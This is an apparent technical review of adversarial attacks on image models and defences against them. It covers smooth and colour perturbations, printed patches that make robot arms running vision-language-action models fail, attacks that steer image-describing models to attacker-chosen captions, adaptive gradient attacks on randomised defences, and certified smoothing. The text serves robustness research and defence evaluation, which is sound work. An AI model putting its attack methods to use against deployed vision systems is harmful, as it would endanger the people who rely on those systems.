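*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) explains geometrically why a smooth attack has to change the image more than an unrestricted one. Close to an image, the boundary between two classes is roughly flat, so the shortest way across is at a right angle to it. That direction is usually rough, so SmoothFool blurs it and moves the image along the blurred direction to the boundary. Because the real boundary curves, the method repeats these steps until the classifier's answer changes.

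If the blurred direction makes an angle θ with the direct one, the perturbation has to be 1/cos θ times as large, which is twice as large at 60 degrees and nearly six times at 80. Dabouei and colleagues note that this angle is wide in practice because the gradients are rough, so the required change often pushes pixels below black or above white. Clipping each of those pixels separately to the valid range would make the perturbation rough again, particularly at edges in the picture, so their method also reduces the change in the surrounding pixels.

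The same geometry gives a rough reading of the low-frequency results on ImageNet. The lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction contains 1/64 of all components. If the direct route to the boundary were spread evenly over the components, changes confined to this band would have to be eight times as large. The measured increase was 58%, which corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees between the direct route and the band. About 40% of the route's squared strength would lie in the band. Real boundaries aren't flat, so this is only an indication, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful changes are mainly fine noise.

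Dabouei and colleagues measure a perturbation's roughness by how much blurring changes it, which is close to one of the two measures proposed in 2026. They report that very smooth perturbations exist for widely used networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that smoothness makes perturbations more effective against existing defences and more likely to transfer between models. They keep the perturbation smooth rather than the whole attacked image, because forcing the image to be smooth can destroy its structure.

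Attackers who print their perturbations have practical reasons to keep them smooth. Printers reproduce fine patterns less accurately than broad ones, and cameras don't record sharp differences between adjacent pixels well. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues therefore added a TV term to the objective of a printed attack. According to Dabouei and colleagues, this made the perturbations easier to produce physically and more effective outside the computer. Such an attack would be relatively smooth even if the attacker didn't know about TV selection.

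### Hiding changes in texture

An attacker can also make a perturbation smooth only where the picture is smooth, which is the aim of *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019). The method first gives each pair of nearby pixels a weight, which is high if their colours are similar, as on a plain wall, and low if they differ, as at the outline of the cat's ear. At every step, the attack then smooths the perturbation strongly across pairs with high weights and hardly at all across pairs with low ones. The resulting perturbation is smooth on the wall and noisy in the fur, and it can change sharply at the outline.

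This pattern exploits a weakness of TV, because random changes add roughness to the wall but, on average, none to the fur. If the attacker confines the random changes to the fur and shifts the whole wall by the same amount, the expected TV hardly changes, apart from a small effect where the two areas meet.

Zhang and colleagues added the smoothing to Carlini and Wagner's attack. They report that, in their comparison, the new attack succeeds at least as often as the original, with smaller changes. The smaller changes are surprising, because an additional restriction can't reduce the smallest change that works. The original attack had evidently not found the smallest change, and the smoothing helped the search.

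They also built a tool that exaggerates suspicious patterns in a single image. It relies on the assumption that natural images are locally smooth, which is close to the assumption behind TV selection. In their example, the tool makes several standard attacks plainly visible, but the image attacked with their own method still looks like the original.

The experiments by Akan and colleagues don't isolate the effect of penalizing TV, though their attack seems the most direct test of the premise because its objective includes the TV of the whole attacked image. The comparison version drops both the TV term and a term that keeps pixel values in range, and the paper gives no TV values for either version. Their method also keeps changing the image until the model errs, so a high success rate is little evidence of how much the penalty hinders the attack. The signal-to-noise ratios reported for image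 quality also need caution, because they run from 338 to 392, far outside the measure's normal range, where values around 40 already indicate a barely visible change.

### Changing colours and moving pixels

So far the attacker has chosen a separate change for each pixel and then made neighbouring changes similar. A colour attack instead applies one rule to the whole picture, such as making one shade of green slightly bluer wherever it occurs. Cassidy Laidlaw and Soheil Feizi proposed attacks of this type in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), and Ghiasi and colleagues list them among the attacks powerful against existing defences. Ghiasi and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Hosseini and Poovendran, which holds brightness constant and searches for the smallest change in colour saturation that causes the model to make a mistake.

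Pixels that share a colour before such a change still share one afterwards, so flat areas stay flat. Elsewhere, the effect depends on how much the rule changes the differences between similar colours. If the rule works on each channel separately and always leaves two values between 0.9 and 1.1 times as far apart as before, TV can't change by more than 10%, however far the whole picture shifts towards blue. If the attacker lowers every red value in the clean sky by 20 levels, and none reaches 0, its TV remains 590.

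Spatial attacks move pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. Chaowei Xiao and colleagues described such attacks in 2018, and simpler ones only rotate or shift the image. The TV of a single row of pixels is the total of its rises and falls in brightness. Stretching one part of the row and squeezing another changes where the rises and falls occur but not their size. If the attacker fills in the new pixels by averaging their neighbours, the row's TV cannot increase.

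In two dimensions, a warp can also lengthen or shorten outlines, but this changes TV very little. Take a square 100 pixels wide that is 102 levels lighter than its background. Moving one side outwards by one pixel lengthens the outline from 400 pixels to 402, so TV rises by 0.5%. The same move changes 100 pixels by 102 levels each, which is more than any budget in this field would allow.

A defender can therefore learn almost nothing about such attacks from TV, although this arithmetic doesn't measure how often they succeed. Adding noise doesn't undo the attacks either, because every noisy copy has the same altered colours or displaced outline.

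### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used an image generator to make adversarial patches that look like normal pictures. It tested the patches on models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm.

In simulation, a robot running the model OpenVLA failed to complete its task in 23.5% of attempts without a patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place. With the adversarial patch, it failed in every attempt when the attacker had full access to the model, and in 86.0% when the attacker could see only the movements the model chose. A second model, π0-FAST, failed in 20.8% of attempts with an ordinary picture and in all of them with the adversarial patch, under either level of access. The ordinary picture is an important control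 because putting any new object in view disturbs these robots.

In one set of tasks, a patch covering 2% of the image caused a failure rate of 77%, and a patch covering 5% caused a rate of 99%. Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in front of a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view and resumed when they removed it. They demonstrated this on only one task and without a failure rate, but it shows that a patch can still work after it is printed and captured by a camera.

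To check that their patches looked natural, Han and colleagues placed eight of them in ten simulated scenes and measured image quality in six ways, including the average TV inside the patch. Their patches were closer to the unpatched scene than those from three older attacks and had less fine, noisy texture. When the attacker had full access, the older patches were often only about as effective as the new ones, so a lot of their roughness was evidently unnecessary.

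The masking rule described earlier covers the roughest square, so it could cover the bread or the basket instead of a patch this smooth. Choosing among noisy copies is unlikely to help either. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the camera images, the robots still failed in 98% to 100% of attempts and followed the attacker's chosen movement about as consistently as they did without noise. If nearly every noisy copy leads to failure, a selection rule has hardly any good ones to choose from.

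Promptfoo's *Full-Spectrum Diffusion Attack*, a security database entry, summarises a 2025 paper on perturbations spread over all frequencies. According to the entry, these perturbations make image-describing models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL give a description chosen by the attacker, even after JPEG compression or blurring. The entry gives no success rates and lists no independent reproduction.

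Full-spectrum perturbations are also weaker counterexamples than smooth ones because, like random noise, they contain all frequencies and so may add a good deal of TV. The reported results, if correct, show that removing the high frequencies isn't enough to stop the attack, but they don't show that the attacked images are smooth.

### What smoothness costs the attacker

A defender could still argue that the rule makes attacks harder. It has some value if keeping the image smooth makes attacks fail more often or requires more visible changes.

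Some evidence suggests that restricting an attack to low frequencies makes it less successful. On ImageNet, an attack confined to the lowest thirty-second of the frequencies succeeded only 56% of the time. The effect is clearest on small images. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with full access to the model and a budget of eight levels.

| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Attack success |
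|---|---|
| All 32 | 54.6% |
| Lowest 16 | 46.4% |
| Lowest 8 | 37.0% |
| Lowest 4 | 26.5% |

The classifier gets 12.9% of clean images wrong, and the success rates probably include those. If so, the unrestricted attack adds about 42 percentage points of error, and the attack limited to the lowest eight frequencies adds 24. The limited attack therefore causes 58% as much added error with less than a tenth of the components. The researchers attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size, since a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has few frequencies. Camera images are usually much larger, so the ImageNet results are the better guide to most practical uses.

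A more general drawback is that people notice broad, faint blotches more easily than fine noise of the same strength. At 16 levels, Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. The subject of the picture was still easy to recognise. This visibility matters if somebody inspects the images, but many systems process pictures that nobody looks at. Even when somebody does look, a smooth change can pass for a shadow, as Dabouei and colleagues point out. They argue that this lets the attacker make the change stronger.

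The larger problem for the defender is that an attacker has to accept the larger or more visible changes of a smooth attack only if the defence works against rough perturbations. By the earlier calculation, TV selection leaves rough perturbations almost intact, so an attacker gains almost nothing by switching to a smooth attack. TV reconstruction, by contrast, can remove nearly all of a rough perturbation from a plain background, which gives the attacker a reason to switch. A test of whether TV selection makes attacks harder would compare the smallest rough perturbation that defeats a randomly chosen noisy copy with the smallest one that defeats the smoothest copy. If the two are the same size, the selection rule hasn't made the attack harder.

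## Adaptive attacks on randomised defences

An attacker who knows about TV selection can run the whole defence, including the noise and the selection, inside the attack and search for a perturbation that still works afterwards. The attacker doesn't have to keep the image smooth. The defence seems to make this search hard, because gradient-based attacks need a reliable gradient and both the noise and the selection interfere with that.

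Each run of the defence adds different noise and so produces a different gradient, and the defender will draw new noise again when the image arrives. Choosing the copy with the lowest TV also makes the loss jump wherever the choice changes. If copy 3 has a TV of 33,700.2 and copy 8 has a TV of 33,700.5, the defence passes copy 3 to the model until a tiny change to the input gives copy 8 the lower TV. The model then receives a different noise pattern, and the loss has no gradient at that point.

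In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients "stochastic" when they depend on random draws, and "shattered" when a step in the defence has no usable derivative. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on obstructed gradients of some kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that when a defence obstructs the attacker's search, perturbations that fool the model still exist and are only harder to find. Athalye and colleagues add that a longer search doesn't make a defence more robust. If an attack on one defence takes one second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, the two defences are equally robust.

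### Two tools for the attacker

To attack a randomised defence, the attacker draws several noise patterns, computes the gradient of the loss for each, and moves the image along the average gradient. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. The resulting perturbation is effective across the whole distribution of noise, so the attacker doesn't need to know which pattern the defender will draw.

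Suppose the useful part of the gradient at one pixel is a fifth as large as the random variation between draws. A single draw then gives the right direction 58% of the time, an average over 20 draws 81%, and an average over 100 draws 98%.

When a defence includes a step without a usable derivative, an attacker can approximate the derivative using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simple differentiable step when computing the gradient backwards. If the defence returns an image much like its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, so the attacker computes the model's gradient at the treated image and applies it to the untreated one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward direction as well was far less effective in the cases they describe, and sometimes failed completely.

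### TV reconstruction under an adaptive attack

TV reconstruction and image quilting are both random and hard to differentiate, so the 2018 attack on them combined the two tools for handling these problems. Guo and colleagues had failed to break their own defences with white-box attacks, and attributed much of this to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results, in which the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy. They then attacked again, with a random wrong class as the target for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The model gave the target class every time, so its accuracy fell to 0%.

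The paper gives two different figures for the typical change the attack makes to each pixel value: 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the summary table. The table is probably right. The text also gives the attack's budget as 0.01, using Guo and colleagues' ratio of perturbation size to image size, and for image values around 0.5 that implies a change of 0.005, or 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. If so, the adaptive attack needed only about a sixth of the strength of the fixed attacks that TV reconstruction had partly withstood.

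The random resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues also failed. They had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed averaging over more of them as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random choices and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of eight levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

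### Attacks without averaging

Averaging seems to take a lot of computation, but attacks on many randomised defences don't need it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran earlier adaptive attacks using one random draw per step, more suitable step sizes and, in some cases, more steps. The table shows three of the five defences they tested.

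| Defence | Gradients computed, with averaging | Attack success | Gradients computed, one draw per step | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

This is because many small steps already average over the noise. In the made-up example, an attacker could split 100 gradients into five steps of 20 draws each or 100 steps of one draw each. Either way, the pixel ends up on the right side of its starting value about 95% of the time, provided the useful part of the gradient stays the same throughout.

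Averaging over several random draws at each step helps when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing with a noise strength of 0.5 and a perturbation budget of eight levels. Using 1,000 gradient computations, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. At a noise strength of 0.25, the one-draw attack did well if it ran for enough steps. The noise strengths discussed for TV selection are lower, at around 0.1.

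### Robustness and invariance

A defender could respond by adding more noise, but the model must then work on noisier images. Defenders usually train the model on noisy images to make it invariant to the noise, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever noise pattern they draw. Gao and colleagues point out that a perfectly invariant model makes the defence pointless, since its answers are the same as if nobody had added noise.

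The paper proves a version of this in a very simple setting. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defence adds a random number whose mean is also 1, so it shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. Retraining corrects for the shift, and a vote over many draws then removes the effect of the remaining randomness.

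The percentages below come from their formulas, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5. Both values were chosen for this example.

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Right answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
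| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column is the robustness that Gao and colleagues measure. It is highest for the classifier that the noise harms most, and returns to its original value once voting makes the classifier invariant. In the middle column, the classifier that appears most robust gives the fewest right answers under attack, because the noise has already ruined many answers that the attacker could have spoiled.

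TV selection adds noise with an average of zero, which corresponds to the third row. In this example, then, a single noisy copy does worse than no defence, with or without an attack. But the input here has only one dimension, and the attack uses all of it. In a real image, noise might disturb a finely tuned perturbation more than it disturbs the picture.

Experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, show the same trade-off in real networks. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in succession, using up to six. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost always failed against a network that had not been trained on such noise, but succeeded much more often after it had been.

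The researchers see a use for random preprocessing against attackers who know little about it and can send only a few queries. They also exclude the certificates of randomised smoothing from their criticism.

### Weak and strong attacks on the same defence

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is poorly designed. The designers of BaRT reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, measured against an attack that used BPDA with small trained networks in place of the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence and compared several ways of computing the gradient, using Imagenette, a budget of 16/255, and 40 steps with gradient averaging.

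| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy of BaRT |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Small trained networks as substitutes | 52.3% |
| Pretending the transformations do nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, substitutes elsewhere | 25.2% |

The trained substitutes were worse than no substitute. One reason is that each output pixel of such a network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not imitate a crop, which can move part of the picture much further.

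Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. The defence averages the model's predictions over several transformed copies. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over ten runs on the same attacked images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks | 61.1% | 85.5% |
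| Ordinary gradient averaging | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the apparent robustness of the same defence falls from 85.5% to 6.3% under an improved attack. The improved attack averages the model's raw class scores over the draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to the gradients that agree best between draws, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adding only momentum reduced accuracy to 23%, while adding the other improvements without momentum reduced it to 51%.

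Randomness still helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was nearly 30% under the strongest attack. But an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 45.3% on the same test and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

### DRIFT and checks for obstructed gradients

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) accept that averaging gradients defeats most random defences, and try to make the average less useful. DRIFT sends each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. The filters are trained to keep the model's answers correct while making the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so the gradients should largely cancel when an attacker averages them.

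The DRIFT experiments also show that a fixed attack can make a weak defence look as good as a much stronger one. One set of filters was trained without the goal of making the gradients disagree. With ResNet-v2, these filters kept 75.7% accuracy against attacks on the bare model, but only 3.7% against an adaptive attack. The complete DRIFT kept 76.2% and 53.8%, respectively.

The adaptive result for the complete version is probably also too high. Guesmi and Shafique used 40 steps with only five random draws per step in their main tests. They increased the number of draws in a separate experiment with the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

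| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, especially at the larger budgets. If the choice of filter is the only random element, though, the attacker can replace random draws with the exact average gradient, computed through each of the four filters. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

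The paper's most prominent adaptive figures, such as 60.2% for ResNet-v2, come from an attack that adds a backward approximation to averaging. Averaging alone was a stronger attack, leaving 53.8%. The filters have exact gradients, so the approximation only made the attacker's gradients less accurate.

Guesmi and Shafique also ran three checks for obstructed gradients. They report that the gradients are neither extremely small nor extremely large, that they closely match measured changes in the loss, and that a plot of the loss around an image is smooth. The second check is weak evidence because it compares slopes along random directions, and in an image with 150,528 values a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. With the reported median gradient size of 1.67, a typical slope would be about 0.003. The reported median mismatches are 0.005 to 0.008, so the error is larger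 than the slope itself. The plot also uses random directions, along which an attack would hardly ever move.

A more common checklist comes from the 2018 work. It lists five warning signs:

- one-step attacks do better than repeated ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks fail even with an unlimited budget;
- random search finds perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss;
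- a larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers now treat the absence of these signs as proof that the gradients are sound. They argue that the list doesn't cover every case, and are mainly concerned about defences that inject noise into the network. DRIFT illustrates the problem, because its accuracy falls as the budget grows, as it should, yet the attack at 4/255 with five draws overstated its robustness by at least 19 points.

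### Smoothing in a 2026 test

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence scores that some systems compute for each answer and use to reject answers with low scores. The attack leaves the answer unchanged, but lowers the score of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. The measure is again the AUROC, here the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

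The researchers then smoothed one such score with random noise and compared attacks made for the unsmoothed score with attacks that averaged gradients over the noise. The results below are for GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with a budget of 8/255.

| Model and noise strength | No attack | Attack made without smoothing | Attack aimed at smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
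| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

Smoothing looks excellent against the fixed attack (third column) but nearly useless against the adaptive one (fourth column). Without smoothing, the attack lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score to 0.143, so the noise made little difference once the attacker accounted for it. Doubling the noise strength helped noticeably against the fixed attack but hardly at all against the adaptive one.

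Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this comparison on only two of their four models and don't extend the result to the others. A confidence score may also be easier to manipulate than an answer. Still, the noise here was up to five times the attacker's budget, a ratio similar to the one suggested for TV selection.

### What this implies for TV selection

Searches found no published attack on TV selection, so applying these attacks to it is an inference. The copy that reaches the model is the attacked image plus a noise pattern. Raising an input value by 0.01 raises the same value in the chosen copy by 0.01, unless the choice switches to another copy or the value reaches 0 or 1. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient as if the defence did nothing, and the result is exact almost everywhere. For TV reconstruction, the same method only approximated the gradient, but it still reduced accuracy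 to 0%.

The attacker also faces almost the same noise as without selection, because all copies have nearly equal TV and the rule therefore behaves much like one random draw. Any rule for picking one of ten Gaussian noise patterns can shift the average noise by at most 1.54 standard deviations in any direction. With noise of 0.1, this shift has an L2 norm of at most 0.154. A perturbation that changes every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by eight levels has an L2 norm of 12.2, about 80 times as large.

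An attack that works on average over the noise should therefore usually work against TV selection too. If the attack fools the model on 90% of random draws and smoothness is unrelated to the outcome, the model will classify the smoothest copy correctly 10% of the time. At best, a selection rule would find a correctly classified copy whenever one exists among the ten, which would raise accuracy to 65%. For an attack that works on 99% of draws, the two figures are 1% and 10%. The earlier calculations don't suggest that TV selection comes close to the best case, but a test is needed to settle this.

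Some versions of the rule would be even easier to attack. If the copies have different noise strengths, the attacker only has to consider the weakest. An attacker who learns reused seeds can optimise against the exact noise patterns. The inference doesn't apply to masked copies, which can differ greatly in how much of the perturbation they contain.

### A fair adaptive test

A fair test would let the attacker know everything about the defence except the actual noise it draws, and would run an equally strong attack on a control that picks a copy at random. It could use ten copies of each image with noise of 0.1, and perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

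1. Attack with one fresh run of the defence per step. Try several step sizes and continue for at least 1,000 steps, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than that before accuracy levelled off.
2. Average over 5, 20 and 100 runs of the defence per step. In each run, draw ten patterns, select the smoothest copy, and compute the model's gradient at that copy. Keep increasing the number of runs until accuracy stops falling.
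3. Repeat the attack with a gradual version of the selection in the backward pass, which gives every copy some weight and smoother copies more. This lets the attacker exploit any influence of the input on the choice.
4. For each image, keep the perturbation that does the most damage. Choose it with one set of random draws and measure the final accuracy with another, so that a lucky draw doesn't decide the result.
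5. Run the defence many times on each finished image, say 100, and report the average accuracy with its uncertainty.

In the last step, counting a single wrong answer in 20 runs as a successful attack would be unfair to the defence, because a model that answers a clean image correctly on 98% of draws will still give at least one wrong answer a third of the time. AutoAttack's components usually stop at the first wrong answer, which helps explain their poor results against random transformations. Requiring ten wrong answers out of ten is too strict on the attacker, since an attack that works on 90% of draws would pass only 35% of the time.

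The control passes on one of the ten copies at random and faces its own adaptive attack, with the same number of gradient computations. The experimenter should then test each set of attacked images on both defences. If the images made for the random copy fool TV selection just as often, the attacker didn't need to know about the selection rule. If TV selection withstands those images better but does no better than the control against attacks aimed at it, the rule has only hindered attackers who don't account for it. Selection has added robustness only if it still outperforms the random copy when the attacker's search includes the selection rule.

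## Selecting one copy compared with other uses of several copies

A defender who has made ten noisy copies of an image can run the model on all ten instead of keeping only one. The defender can then take a vote, group the answers by meaning, or compare the model's internal features across copies. These methods use information from the model, while TV selection uses only the pixels. TV selection therefore picks the same copy whether the image is going to CLIP or to LLaVA, even though a perturbation that fools one of them may not affect the other.

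An attacker who can fool the model may also be able to fool a signal that comes from it, so it is important to know whether anyone has attacked both together.

### Voting and its certificate

Suppose a classifier labels a noisy copy of an attacked image correctly 70% of the time. If smoothness is unrelated to whether the label is correct, TV selection is also right 70% of the time. A majority vote over five copies is right 84% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies is almost always right. But if a single copy is labeled correctly only 30% of the time, and the wrong labels agree, the five-copy vote is right 16% of the time. Voting makes the most likely label even more likely to be chosen, so it does worse than one random copy against an attack that works on most draws of the noise.

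Randomised smoothing takes the vote over a very large number of copies with Gaussian noise of strength σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker can move the image before the winning answer can change. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)].

Here p₊ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent answer, and p₋ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the change to each pixel separately.

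If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the classifier labels at least 90% of an image's noisy copies "cat", no other answer exceeds 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.128. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked one. If the attacker moves the image by 0.05, or half a standard deviation, the share of "cat" can fall from 90% to 78% at worst. The certificate ends at 0.128, where the share can fall to 50%.

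A change of 0.128, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. An attack that moves every value by eight levels is about 95 times as large. The certified answer may also be wrong, as the Shadow Attack showed.

The defender doesn't know p₊ and has to estimate it from a finite number of copies. The table assumes the best possible result, in which every copy gets the same label, and allows a one in 1,000 chance that the bound is wrong.

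| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p₊ | Certified radius, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.38 |

Ten copies, the number used in most of the TV examples, certify practically nothing even when they all agree.

### Why the certificate doesn't cover a selected copy

The formula describes copies whose noise the defender drew without looking at the result. TV selection compares all ten copies and keeps one, so the noise in the chosen copy no longer follows the original bell curve. The noise distribution also depends on the incoming image, which the attacker controls.

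In the example above, the vote returns "cat" with a radius of 0.128 even though 10% of copies give a wrong answer. If those copies were the smoothest, TV selection would return a wrong answer whenever its ten candidates included at least one of them, which would happen 65% of the time. A certificate has to hold in this worst case, even though the earlier calculations suggest that smoothness and correctness are much less closely connected than this.

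Lyu and colleagues find a similar gap in some earlier methods that adjust the noise to each test image. Those methods' certificates don't cover the whole process, so they aren't sound. The remedy comes from differential privacy, a theory first developed to limit how much published results reveal about any one person's data. Here the data is the image, and if the outputs of all the steps together reveal little about which of two nearby images went in, a small perturbation can't change the final answer much.

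For k steps with noise strengths σ₁ to σₖ, where each step may depend on the noisy results of the steps before it, the radius is

r = [Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)] / (2 · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²)).

This is the radius one would get by optimally averaging k independent noisy measurements of the image and classifying the average. Each extra look at the image reduces its privacy, as an extra measurement would, but using one look to plan the next doesn't reduce it further.

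The formula also gives a valid but weak certificate for TV selection. The rule uses all ten copies, so each counts as a step, and ten copies with noise of 0.1 are only as protective as a single copy with noise of 0.032. If making ten copies, choosing the smoothest and classifying it returns "cat" 90% of the time, the radius is 0.04 instead of 0.128. To reach 0.128, selection would have to raise the share of right answers above 99.99%. The defender would also have to repeat the whole procedure many times and take a vote, losing the advantage of running the model only once. A proof written specifically for TV selection might give a larger radius.

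Adding the untouched image to the candidates reduces this certificate's radius to 0, because that image's noise strength of 0 makes the sum under the square root infinite.

Lyu and colleagues use their own result more productively. In their defence, a small network turns a noisy version of the image into a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The defence multiplies the original image by the mask, adds fresh noise, and classifies a weighted average of the two noisy images. It repeats all these steps for the vote. To get the protection of noise of 0.1 overall, a defender who uses noise of 0.2 in the first image needs noise of about 0.115 in the second.

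The gain comes from masking. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel only by a limited amount can't use the removed ones, and the second look needs only half as much noise for the same protection. This doesn't work against an attacker with a limit on the total squared change, who can put the whole change into the remaining pixels. Accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that the researchers built from CIFAR-10 to test adaptation, and by up to 7.7 points on the face photographs of CelebA. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 1.6 points.

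The proof allows any function to produce the mask, so a defender could compute one from the TV of the first noisy image and still have a valid certificate. Such a mask might not help, because removing the squares with the highest TV would often remove the object being classified, whereas the trained network learns to keep what matters for classification.

### Choosing by a loss that the model computes

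A score can also choose among treatments of different strengths. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, train a network jointly on classification and a side task that needs no labels. They try three side tasks: rebuilding the image from a noisy version, recognising the image's rotation in quarter turns, and giving the same class scores to two altered versions of the image. The side task uses the same internal features as the classifier, so a perturbation that distorts those features should also raise the side-task loss.

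The defence changes each image in small steps that lower the side-task loss, much like a PGD attack run in reverse. The total change to each pixel must stay within a limit, and the right limit depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender doesn't know. The defence therefore tries several limits for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises the loss.

In plots for MNIST and CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, the average side-task loss falls as the limit grows, then levels off at or slightly above the attacker's actual budget. The defender can therefore use the loss to judge roughly when to stop. TV has no comparable levelling-off point, since more smoothing keeps lowering it until the image is flat. But a model-based loss can also lead to the wrong strength. Shi and colleagues found that the usual rotation loss led to limits that were too small, and replaced it with a squared error.

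They also compare their choice with the limit that gives the best accuracy for each image. The difference in accuracy is what the defender loses by relying on the side-task loss instead of the right answer.

Shi and colleagues designed an attack on both the classification and the side task, and report that the defence withstood it. This test is more relevant than a fixed attack but less demanding than an attack whose gradients pass through every purification step and the choice of limit. Lyu and colleagues warn that most defences that adapt to each input at test time remain unproven and vulnerable to improved attacks.

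### Changes in CLIP's features

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, also start from smoothness, but they measure how CLIP's features change when they blur an image with a low-pass filter, which weakens the middle and high frequencies. As the filter gets stronger, the features change gradually for clean images but abruptly for attacked ones, even at an attack budget of one level. The features also change gradually for clean images with added random noise, so the test detects the attack and not just roughness.

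The defence works in four steps.

1. Blur the image and compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which measures whether they point in the same direction.
2. If the similarity is at least 0.85, pass the original image on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, adjust the image in three small steps so that its features move towards those of the blurred version and away from those of the input. No value may change by more than four levels.
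4. Keep the version that scores best on these two aims.

A ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 lowers CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 63.6% to 1.0%. With this defence, accuracy is 58.1% under attack and 62.9% on clean images. A defence that only applies a low-pass filter reaches 34.5% under attack and 56.7% on clean images. Both defences use smoothing, but the one that also measures how CLIP responds keeps accuracy much higher under attack.

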